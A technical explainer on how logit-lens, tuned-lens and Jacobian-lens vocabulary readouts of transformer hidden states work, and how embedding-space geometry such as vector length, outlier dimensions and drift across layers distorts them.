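# How the geometry of embedding space distorts vocabulary readouts of a language model's hidden layers

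## How a hidden state is turned into a list of words

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To choose each token, the model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer produces long lists of numbers, and the model predicts the next token directly from only the last of these lists. A vocabulary readout, also called a lens, converts one of the earlier lists into a ranked list of tokens that a researcher can read. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys it among the methods for putting a model's internal states into human language.

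The explainer *J-Space* (2026) prompted Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, with "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and scored the model's internal state at a range of layers against the vocabulary. "Spider" and "legs" appeared in the resulting word lists after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. The prompt does not contain the word "spider", and a good continuation need not contain it either. The model may well have identified the animal first and retrieved the number of its legs afterwards, but the lists don't establish this, because the calculation that produces them can also raise words for reasons that have little to do with spiders.

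### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A simple example is the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the post that introduced the first of the lenses, gives its dimensions. The model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and an embedding matrix holds a vector of 1,600 numbers for each. The model begins by looking up the vector for every token in the input. Each vector then passes through 48 layers and still has 1,600 numbers at the end. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, and the sequence of these vectors across the layers is called the residual stream.

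A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that in the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out some normalization steps for simplicity,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

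where $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention update. Applying the rule repeatedly, back to the start, gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

A hidden state is therefore the sum of the original token vector $h_0$ and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this additive structure. It describes the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

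Because addition preserves the number of coordinates, the same output matrix can be applied to states from layer 12 and layer 48. Without this, there would be no simple way to read the middle of the network as words. However, the coordinates may not carry the same information at both layers. At each position, the stream starts with a vector for the current token and must end with one suited to predicting the next token. A state from the middle can hold some of each, along with intermediate results, such as the spider, that are neither.

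After the last layer comes the final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size. Many models use LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton's *Layer Normalization* (2016):

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\mu)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of this one vector, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors of $d$ numbers that the model learns in training and then applies to every input alike. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction of the mean:

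$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

The bias is optional in practice. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) write the final normalization with only a gain in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, which uses Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

Doubling every coordinate of $x$ also doubles its RMS, so RMSNorm gives the same output for $x$ and $2x$. The same holds for LayerNorm. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the two outputs differ very slightly.) Before the gain and bias are applied, every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so all of them lie on one sphere. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias moves its centre. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this standard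 fact as a lemma. The normalization step therefore removes differences in overall size, but its gain can still enlarge some coordinates and shrink others just before the scoring.

The scoring itself uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Call the row for token $w$ its token vector, $u_w$. The token's score, its logit, is the dot product of that row with the normalized state: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the products. Softmax then converts the logits $s_w$ into probabilities,

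$$p_w = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}},$$

where the exponential makes every number positive and the division makes them sum to one. A higher logit always means a higher probability, so softmax never changes the order of a list.

The name "unembedding" is a little misleading, because the matrix is used to predict the next token, not to recover the one that went in. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which only multiplies its input by the embedding and unembedding matrices. At best, such a model can reproduce the statistics of which token follows which, so that "Barack" gives a high score to "Obama". There is therefore no general reason to expect the unembedding matrix to be the inverse of the embedding matrix, but GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both.

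### One formula for the lenses

Everything after the last layer can take any vector of the right size as input. A vocabulary readout exploits this by substituting an earlier hidden state, usually after some adjustment:

$$\mathrm{readout}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ is $d \times d$, $b_\ell$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and each layer may have its own pair. The lenses differ in how they set these two quantities. The logit lens leaves the state unchanged, with $A_\ell$ the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ zero. The tuned lens, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023), learns both from data. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), sets $b_\ell$ to zero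 and $A_\ell$ to an average derivative of later final-layer states with respect to the state under study.

A bit of algebra shows how much hangs on this choice. Take RMSNorm without a bias, and write $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix that holds the gain. The logit of token $w$ is then

$$\frac{\langle A_\ell^\top \Gamma u_w,\; h_\ell\rangle + \langle \Gamma u_w,\; b_\ell\rangle}{\mathrm{RMS}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)},$$

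where the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The denominator is positive and the same for every token, so it cannot affect the order. Gong and colleagues make this observation for the J-lens, where the second term vanishes, and conclude that a token's rank depends only on the dot product between the hidden state and one fixed direction belonging to that token. The same goes for the logit lens. With a nonzero $b_\ell$, each token also gets a fixed head start or handicap, whatever the input. A lens of this kind thus comes down to a dictionary of directions, one per token, with or without a fixed allowance for each. Disputes between lenses are disputes about which dictionary to use.

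### Dot product, cosine and distance

A researcher who has a vector and a table of token vectors does not have to use the dot product. There are three common ways to compare a state $h$ with a token vector $u$:

$$h\cdot u = \sum_i h_i u_i, \qquad \cos(h,u) = \frac{h\cdot u}{\|h\|\,\|u\|}, \qquad \|h-u\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-u_i)^2}.$$

The dot product is higher when two vectors point in similar directions, and longer vectors raise it further. The cosine divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, so a smaller value means a closer match. Nearest-token reading labels a vector with the tokens closest to it by cosine or Euclidean distance.

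Suppose a model has hidden states with three coordinates and a vocabulary of three tokens. Let the hidden state be $h = (2, 2, 1)$, which has length 3.

| Token | Token vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (4, 4, −2) | 6.00 | **14** | 0.778 | 4.12 |
| salt | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 4 | **0.943** | 1.73 |
| sea | (2, 1, 2) | 3.00 | 8 | 0.889 | **1.41** |

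The top word for the same state is "boat" by dot product, "salt" by cosine and "sea" by distance. "Boat" has the largest dot product because its vector is long, although its angle to the state is the widest of the three. "Salt" has the smallest angle, but its vector is so short that its dot product is the lowest. "Sea" is in the middle in both angle and length, and it is nearest to the state because the two vectors are about the same length. If all token vectors had the same length, the three rules would always give the same order, so the disagreement comes entirely from differences in token vector length.

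The length of the state also affects the distance rule, but not the other two. Halving the state to $(1, 1, 0.5)$ makes "salt" the nearest token, and tripling the original state to $(6, 6, 3)$ makes "boat" the nearest. The distance rule has now produced all three words, although the state's direction and the winners by dot product and cosine have not changed. Normalizing the state first removes this dependence on its length, but does not correct for the unequal lengths of the token vectors.

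Normalization also changes how confident a readout looks. Without it, softmax applied to the dot products 14, 4 and 8 gives "boat" a probability of 99.7 per cent. RMSNorm with a gain of one and no bias divides the state by $\sqrt{3}$, which lowers this to 96.7 per cent without changing the tokens' order. A rise in the top probability from one layer to the next can therefore come from a change in the scale of the vectors as well as from a growing preference for one token.

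At the last layer, the dot product is the right rule because the model uses it to compute its prediction. "Boat" is therefore the word it would be most likely to output, however close "sea" is. At an earlier layer, the model's computation doesn't determine which rule is right, because the model never multiplies that state by $W_U$, and researchers use more than one rule. Gong and colleagues find candidate words by ranking dot products, which keeps the lengths of the token vectors. When they compare tokens with longer phrases, they scale every token vector to a common length, because the vectors they derive for the phrases have no meaningful absolute size. This scaling is sensible for their purpose, but it can change which word ranks first.

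### Four features of the geometry

With only three coordinates and three tokens, it is easy to inspect every vector. A real model has thousands of coordinates and tens of thousands of tokens, so researchers describe the arrangement of its vectors by a few overall features.

Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measures it in a given layer by the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. Evenly spread directions give 0, and vectors packed into a narrow cone give a value near 1. If every state is scaled to length one, the expected cosine of an independently drawn pair is the squared length of the mean state, so the measure reflects how much direction the states share. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*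 (2026) relays the objection that isotropy properly concerns how evenly variance spreads over the dimensions, which IsoScore measures. A round cloud of vectors far from the origin is isotropic in that sense but strongly anisotropic by average cosine. Average cosine seems more useful for readouts because dot products and cosines are both measured from the origin.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are extreme for most inputs. To find them, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, run 50,000 text fragments through a model and rank all the coordinate values in a layer by absolute size. They count a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value falls within the top 1 per cent. Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), show how much each coordinate contributes to a cosine by splitting it into one term per coordinate,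 $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. In the toy example, the cosine of 0.889 for "sea" splits into 0.444, 0.222 and 0.222. If one coordinate were a hundred times larger than the rest in both vectors, its term would make up almost the whole sum.

Massive activations are extreme values that appear only at particular tokens, often the first one in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Under the test in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), a model has them if the largest magnitude in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Small models show a similar pattern at much lower magnitudes, so *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) drops the fixed threshold and tracks the single largest value instead. A massive activation affects readouts at only a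 handful of positions in a text, unlike an outlier dimension, which affects them at most positions.

Layer-dependent length is the change in the size of hidden states with depth. In the usual design, called pre-LN, each part of a layer normalizes its own copy of the state and adds its output to the unnormalized original. The state's length can therefore grow or shrink until the final normalization. Kan and colleagues track size by the mean absolute value of the coordinates. The ordinary length $\|h_\ell\|$, averaged over many inputs and plotted against the layer number, also works.

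All four can exist in a model whatever the text is about, and each affects the calculation that produces the word list, so the list can reflect the geometry as well as the state. Some researchers read the state directly with the model's own output matrix, assuming that the additive stream keeps the layers similar enough for the resulting words to be meaningful. Others hold that the same information lies along different directions at different layers, so a readout needs a translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. A newer approach defines the reading by causal effect, so "spider" belongs on the list to the extent that the state, on average over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" at that point or later.

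## The case for reading middle layers with the model's own output matrix

A trained translator between hidden states and words may learn to supply words that the state does not contain. The logit lens has nothing to train, so any structure in its word lists must come from the state or from the model's own output weights. It also takes very little compute, since a single run of the model produces the states of every layer.

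It isn't obvious that the lists should make sense. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive, but the output matrix would turn the middle layers into gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real models don't do this. First, each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so the coordinates stay the same unless the model learns to rotate them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favors many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. A model should therefore move from input to output gradually and in roughly the same coordinates. These are only tendencies, and they don't rule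 out a slow drift in the coordinates.

### The first plots of GPT-2

The post tests the idea on the largest GPT-2, using part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its plots are grids with the text's tokens along one axis and the layers along the other, and each cell in the first grid shows the top token at that layer. After "GPT-3, an", early layers gave words such as "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the top guess changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". Most of the early guesses were wrong, but many were sensible.

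A second grid shows how highly each layer ranked the token that eventually came first. In most columns this token was already near the top by the middle of the network. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \log\frac{p_w}{q_w},$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $p$ favours. With the final output as $p$ and each layer's readout as $q$, the divergence fell smoothly with depth. The typical sequence ran from nonsense in the earliest layers, through words of the right part of speech or register, to good guesses, though some columns skipped a stage. These are observations on a few passages and one family of models, and they measure agreement with the final output. They don't show that later layers made use of the intermediate guesses.

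The readout stopped resembling the input after a single layer. This was surprising because one might expect a gradual change across the layers, from resembling the input to resembling the output. The post's initial conclusion was that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and works on predictions from then on.

Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested a check that weakened this conclusion. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping $p$ and $q$ changes its value. With the input as $p$, the divergence still jumped after the first layer, but by far less. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. How well it kept its rank depended on context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers.

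A test with a rare word gives similar evidence. The prompt uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, first to introduce a state of matter and then some other meaning. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. GPT-2 must have kept some record of the word in the meantime to copy it, so a low rank in the logit lens does not mean that the information is gone. At the first "plasma", the input token kept an unusually high rank. The post's guess is that early layers preserve surprising tokens for later copying, but it also reports a counterexample, in which "G" and "PT" faded quickly at their first appearance in the abstract.

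GPT-2's shared matrix may explain part of the abrupt change. Because the same vectors serve for input and output, the readout before the first layer gives nearly all the probability to the current token. That token is almost always a bad prediction of the next one, so moving away from it quickly should help the model predict. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that shared matrices are more similar to the output matrices than to the input matrices of comparable models that keep the two separate. They trace this to the training signal from the output side, which dominates early in training, and they reduced the bias by strengthening the signal from the input side. GPT-2's token vectors are therefore probably suited to prediction from the start, which would make its early layers unrepresentative of how transformers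 in general treat their input.

### Updates that promote words

The plots show that some middle states yield sensible words. Evidence about where those words come from arrived two years later, when Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined what the MLP layers (also called feed-forward layers) add to the stream. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors $v_i$, which the model learned in training. Only the weights $m_i$ depend on the input. Without the final normalization, the score of token $w$ after the update is

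$$u_w\cdot\Big(h+\sum_i m_i v_i\Big) = u_w\cdot h + \sum_i m_i\,(u_w\cdot v_i).$$

Each $v_i$ thus has its own fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and the input determines how strongly that ranking counts.

Geva and colleagues sampled ten such vectors per layer from a 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students then looked for patterns among the 30 top tokens of each vector. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". About 37 per cent of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55 per cent in WikiLM fitted some pattern. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 16 and 23 per cent. The real vectors did better, but tokens from the random ones still fitted a pattern about two-fifths as often, so these patterns need cautious interpretation.

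The complete output of an MLP layer was much harder to read than the individual vectors that add up to it. When annotators left out function words and punctuation, only 12 per cent of the output's top tokens in GPT-2 and 20 per cent in WikiLM fitted a pattern, no more than for random vectors. This matters for the logit lens because a hidden state is an even larger sum.

An intervention gives stronger support than the annotations. Geva and colleagues chose ten vectors in GPT-2 by the tokens they promoted, raised their weights, and cut the toxicity of the generated text by almost half. The vocabulary rankings had correctly indicated how the vectors would affect the output. In a 24-layer GPT-2, MLP layers also displaced the leading token mostly by promoting others. When a layer did this, its largest contributions still gave the displaced token an average score slightly above zero.

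### Why the approximation weakens with distance

Write $g_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds. The last hidden state is then

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} g_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The logit lens scores $h_\ell$ as if it were $h_L$, which amounts to dropping the sum. Two layers before the end, the sum has two terms. At layer 12 of 48 it has 36. The number of terms isn't decisive by itself, though. With RMSNorm and its gain matrix $\Gamma$, token $w$ finishes ahead of token $v$ when

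$$\langle \Gamma(u_w-u_v),\,h_\ell\rangle + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\langle \Gamma(u_w-u_v),\,g_k\rangle > 0.$$

Later layers can add very long vectors without changing the order of two tokens, as long as the vectors change both tokens' logits by the same amount, but even a short vector can reverse the order when the logits are close.

This formula concerns agreement with the final prediction. A researcher looking for "spider" in the middle of the network needs something else, namely that the direction carrying the concept there still matches the token vector for "spider". A small change $\delta$ in the state at layer $\ell$ arrives at the last layer, at the same position in the text, as approximately

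$$(I+G_L)(I+G_{L-1})\cdots(I+G_{\ell+1})\,\delta,$$

where $G_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$'s update with respect to its input. Multiplying out the brackets gives the identity matrix $I$, plus each $G_k$ alone, plus all their products. The logit lens keeps only $I$. Residual connections guarantee that this term is present, but they do not guarantee that the rest is small.

Suppose that each layer turns a direction by 3 degrees, which takes an update only about 5 per cent as long as the vector. Two layers from the end, the direction is at most 6 degrees off, and its cosine with the final one is at least about 0.995. Thirty layers from the end, the angle depends on how the turns combine. If they all go the same way, they add up to 90 degrees and the cosine is zero, so the lens misses the concept entirely. If each goes in a new, unrelated direction, the cosine is still about 0.96 and the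 lens works well. The case for direct reading therefore depends on successive layers not pushing systematically in one direction, which the additive structure alone doesn't guarantee.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, express the approximation in terms of a Taylor series. Let $F$ stand for the final normalization followed by the unembedding matrix. Expanding $F$ around the earlier state gives

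$$F(h_L) = F(h_\ell) + F'(h_\ell)(h_L-h_\ell) + \cdots$$

The logit lens is the zeroth-order term of the expansion. Adding the first-order term brought the readout closer to the model's output, and on GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the plain logit lens does badly, higher orders gave more meaningful tokens. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the correction contains $h_L$ and so draws on everything the later layers compute. Without normalization, $F$ would be linear and the corrected readout would equal the final output at every layer. The expansion is therefore more useful for showing what the logit lens leaves out than for reading $h_\ell$ by itself. Chen and colleagues note that the remainder need not vanish as the order rises, and they present their expansions as ways to rewrite the computation, not to minimize error.

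*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found the same pattern in a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the logit lens captured much of the same content as the J-lens in later layers but failed in earlier ones. On a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below about 58 per cent of the model's depth.

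### How researchers use it now

Many current users read only the upper layers. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, asked whether models pass through Latin letters when they convert a word from one non-Latin script to another. As Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in the Devanagari script, the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" of the romanized form appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters did. The researchers counted the generation steps at which a romanized fragment had a probability above 10 per cent, and found such steps for all five target scripts. They used only the last ten layers, both because earlier probabilities can be poorly calibrated, which matters for a fixed threshold, and because they could see romanized fragments in those ten layers in individual examples. The result supports a romanized stage but doesn't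 show much about where it begins.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines fake-news detectors that had to answer with one of two letters. The top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead, so the paper locates the informative signal in the upper layers.

The logit lens is most reliable in the last few layers, where *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why models miscount the letters in a word. For prompts that a model had answered wrongly, Datta and colleagues tracked the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by roughly 20 percentage points in total over the last two layers. Because they selected only wrong answers, the gap had to be positive by the end, so the useful finding is where it grew.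 That finding should also be interpreted cautiously, because the gap depends on the scale of the scores as well. They also replaced internal activations with those from other prompts and found one attention head in Qwen's final layer that consistently worked against the correct answer. This result agrees with the lens but accounts for only part of the effect.

A missing answer is harder to interpret than a word that appears in the readout, because the hidden state may lack the answer or may hold it along directions that the output matrix doesn't pick up. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tracked the margin between the correct answer's logit and that of its strongest rival in models that answer questions about images. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5, they describe layers 0 to 16 as a "silent phase", with the correct answer emerging from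 about layer 21. A comparison at the level of whole answers suggests that the lens does miss information. The margin ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 72 per cent of the time in LLaVA and 63 per cent in Qwen2-VL, where chance is 50. A linear classifier trained on the hidden states reached 96 and 97 per cent. The classifier had the benefit of labelled examples, but it could succeed only because the states contained the information.

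*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, includes the logit lens with two warnings: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. Researchers who need the early layers often choose another method. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens because intermediate features may lie in different subspaces from the final ones. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, whose author replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, prefers the J-lens in practice because it seems to work well after averaging over as few as ten prompts of 128 tokens. Since the J-lens can be fitted with so little computation, saving computation is no longer much of a reason to choose the logit lens, and its main remaining advantage is that it requires no fitting.

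## The case for training a separate translation for each layer

The logit lens requires no fitting, but this is only an advantage if the output matrix can already read the hidden states. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states the assumption that a concept in a middle layer must already lie along the direction it will have at the output. GPT-2 satisfied this closely enough to make the logit lens popular, but several later open models did not. Those failures led Belrose and colleagues to train an adapter for each layer, which they call a translator. They worked in 2023 on models of at most 20 billion parameters, so most of their exact figures are now of historical interest. Their reasoning about geometry is still the basis of the case for translation, and researchers have since tested it on much larger models.

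### Where direct reading failed

In 2021, the creator of the logit lens found that direct reading extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo models, and tried a partial repair that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers in between. On a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, even this version gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible continuation. The same calculation may therefore return the input token for one model and a prediction of the next word for another.

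Belrose and colleagues also found a less visible fault. Take the model's final output at every position in a large body of text and average the probability it gives to each token $v$. Call this average $\bar p(v)$, and let $\bar q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the readout at layer $\ell$. The readout is unbiased if the two agree for every token, and the size of the bias is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}.$$

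Errors in individual readouts don't add to this bias if they cancel over the whole text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept. Each bit is a factor of two, so the readout underestimated token probabilities by a factor of 16 to 32 on average (a geometric mean, with each token weighted by how often the model predicts it). By the same measure, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

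Belrose and colleagues point out a problem with reading the sequence of lists as a change of mind. An observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. If the logit lens always underrates the same tokens in the middle layers, their later rise is predictable and gives no information about the text. Layers need not behave like rational agents, but part of the movement from layer to layer is still independent of the input.

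The logit lens is unreliable partly because it omits the average of the later layers' updates. If that average is large, the model may rely on it as a constant, and without it the normalization and output matrix receive vectors unlike those they received in training. Adding a learned constant $b_\ell$ to the state corrects for the missing average.

The other source is representational drift. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared layers by treating each matrix as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine, which ignores overall size. Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the result. With these removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance matrix at the final layer often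 differed sharply from those at the layers before it.

This evidence is indirect, because a layer that adds new information changes the covariance even if every old concept stays where it was, and a perfectly round cloud of states could rotate without changing its covariance. In a more direct test, Belrose and colleagues applied the translator trained for one layer to the states of another and measured how much the predictions worsened. Neighbouring layers could mostly share a translator with little worsening. Predictions worsened more when the two layers' covariances were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between covariance similarity and the amount of worsening. They also worsened more when a translator trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case.

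### Fitting the translators

The tuned lens learns both adjustable parts of the general readout formula, the matrix $A_\ell$ and the constant vector $b_\ell$, which together make up an affine map. The language model itself stays frozen. Training changes only these two, so as to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big],$$

where $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at one position and $p$ is the model's final distribution there. The actual next word in the text plays no part. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that the translator would have no incentive to learn facts about language that the model itself doesn't know.

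The tuned lens was trained on held-out text from each model's own pretraining data where possible, and otherwise mostly on the validation set of the Pile, a large public collection. Each translator began as the identity matrix with zero bias, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 66 million in all, and a full set of translators needed less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Learning a new output matrix for each layer instead took many more parameters, because such a matrix needs a row for every token in the vocabulary, and often gave worse predictions.

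Belrose and colleagues judged the tuned lens by perplexity, which is low when a readout gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely words. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity varied less between separately trained models. Its perplexity also fell fairly smoothly with depth, and its bias was much smaller than the logit lens's. The translators remained usable after the model was trained further. Belrose and colleagues applied the translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. On general text, the copied set was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a set trained on Vicuna, and on conversations they found no significant difference.

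A similar method appeared at about the same time. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, used linear regression to predict the hidden state at a later layer from the state at an earlier one:

$$\min_A \sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)}\big\|^2.$$

Regression trained on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences improved on direct reading at every layer of the largest GPT-2. Up to layer 44 of 48, it raised the rate at which the top token matched the model's final choice by more than 20 percentage points. The gain was larger in BERT, which fills in blanks. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a blank, direct reading at layer 12 of 24 gave "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the regression gave "2009" and "2008". BERT's final choices also referred to time, but they were names of months rather than years.

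Regression is fitted to the whole final state, including parts that don't affect the output, whereas a tuned lens is trained only to reproduce the distribution over words. In an unrestricted regression, outlier dimensions don't worsen the fit of the others, because each output coordinate has its own row of the matrix. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the map through a bottleneck of 1 per cent of the model's width, so minimising squared error can fit the coordinates that vary most at the expense of the others.

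### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A trained readout can exploit correlations in the states that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the directions that the tuned lens depends on and erased them from the model. They erased a direction by replacing each state's component along it with the average over the dataset. They used the average instead of zero because a large constant component can act as a bias, and removing it does damage even if it carries no information about the input. They searched for the direction whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

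At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model's final output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive, since its output changed by at least 0.002 bits even for directions the lens hardly used.

In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the two outputs change in the same way, not just by similar amounts. For one token at a time, they replaced the state's content along the ten most influential directions with content from another text, then compared the resulting shifts in probability. In Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed more closely at later layers, and agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on features irrelevant to the model, but they do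 not show that the words it produces describe what the layer has computed.

### What an affine map can and cannot correct

In the earlier toy vocabulary of "boat" (4, 4, −2), "salt" (1, 1, 0) and "sea" (2, 1, 2), the state (2, 2, 1) gave dot products of 14, 4 and 8. If a middle layer's states all have a constant (0, 0, 6) added to them, this state becomes (2, 2, 7) and the dot products become 2, 4 and 20. "Sea" now ranks above "boat" because of the constant, which is unrelated to the text. Adding a bias of (0, 0, −6) restores the original order.

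The matrix can correct the other simple distortions. It can reverse a rotation of the coordinates, shrink a coordinate that is a hundred times too large, or remove a tilt that two coordinates share. If the final state were $Mh_\ell + c$ for every input, setting $A_\ell = M$ and $b_\ell = c$ would reproduce the model's output exactly. Even a map without a bias, like the one in *Jump to Conclusions*, can partly correct a shifted mean when the states have a strong common direction, because the matrix can use that direction as a constant.

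An affine translation for each layer doesn't work if the correction depends on the input. Suppose the model must decide whether two clues agree, and the state holds each clue as a coordinate equal to 1 or −1. The answer is yes for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An affine score $c_1x + c_2y + c_0$ has the same average, $c_0$, over the yes cases and over the no cases, so it can't rank every yes above every no, though a small MLP can. If a later layer does this step, an affine translator for the earlier layer can't reproduce it, even though the state contains everything needed for the answer. The same map must also handle both ordinary tokens and the few positions with massive activations, and it can't use information that the model still holds at other positions in the text.

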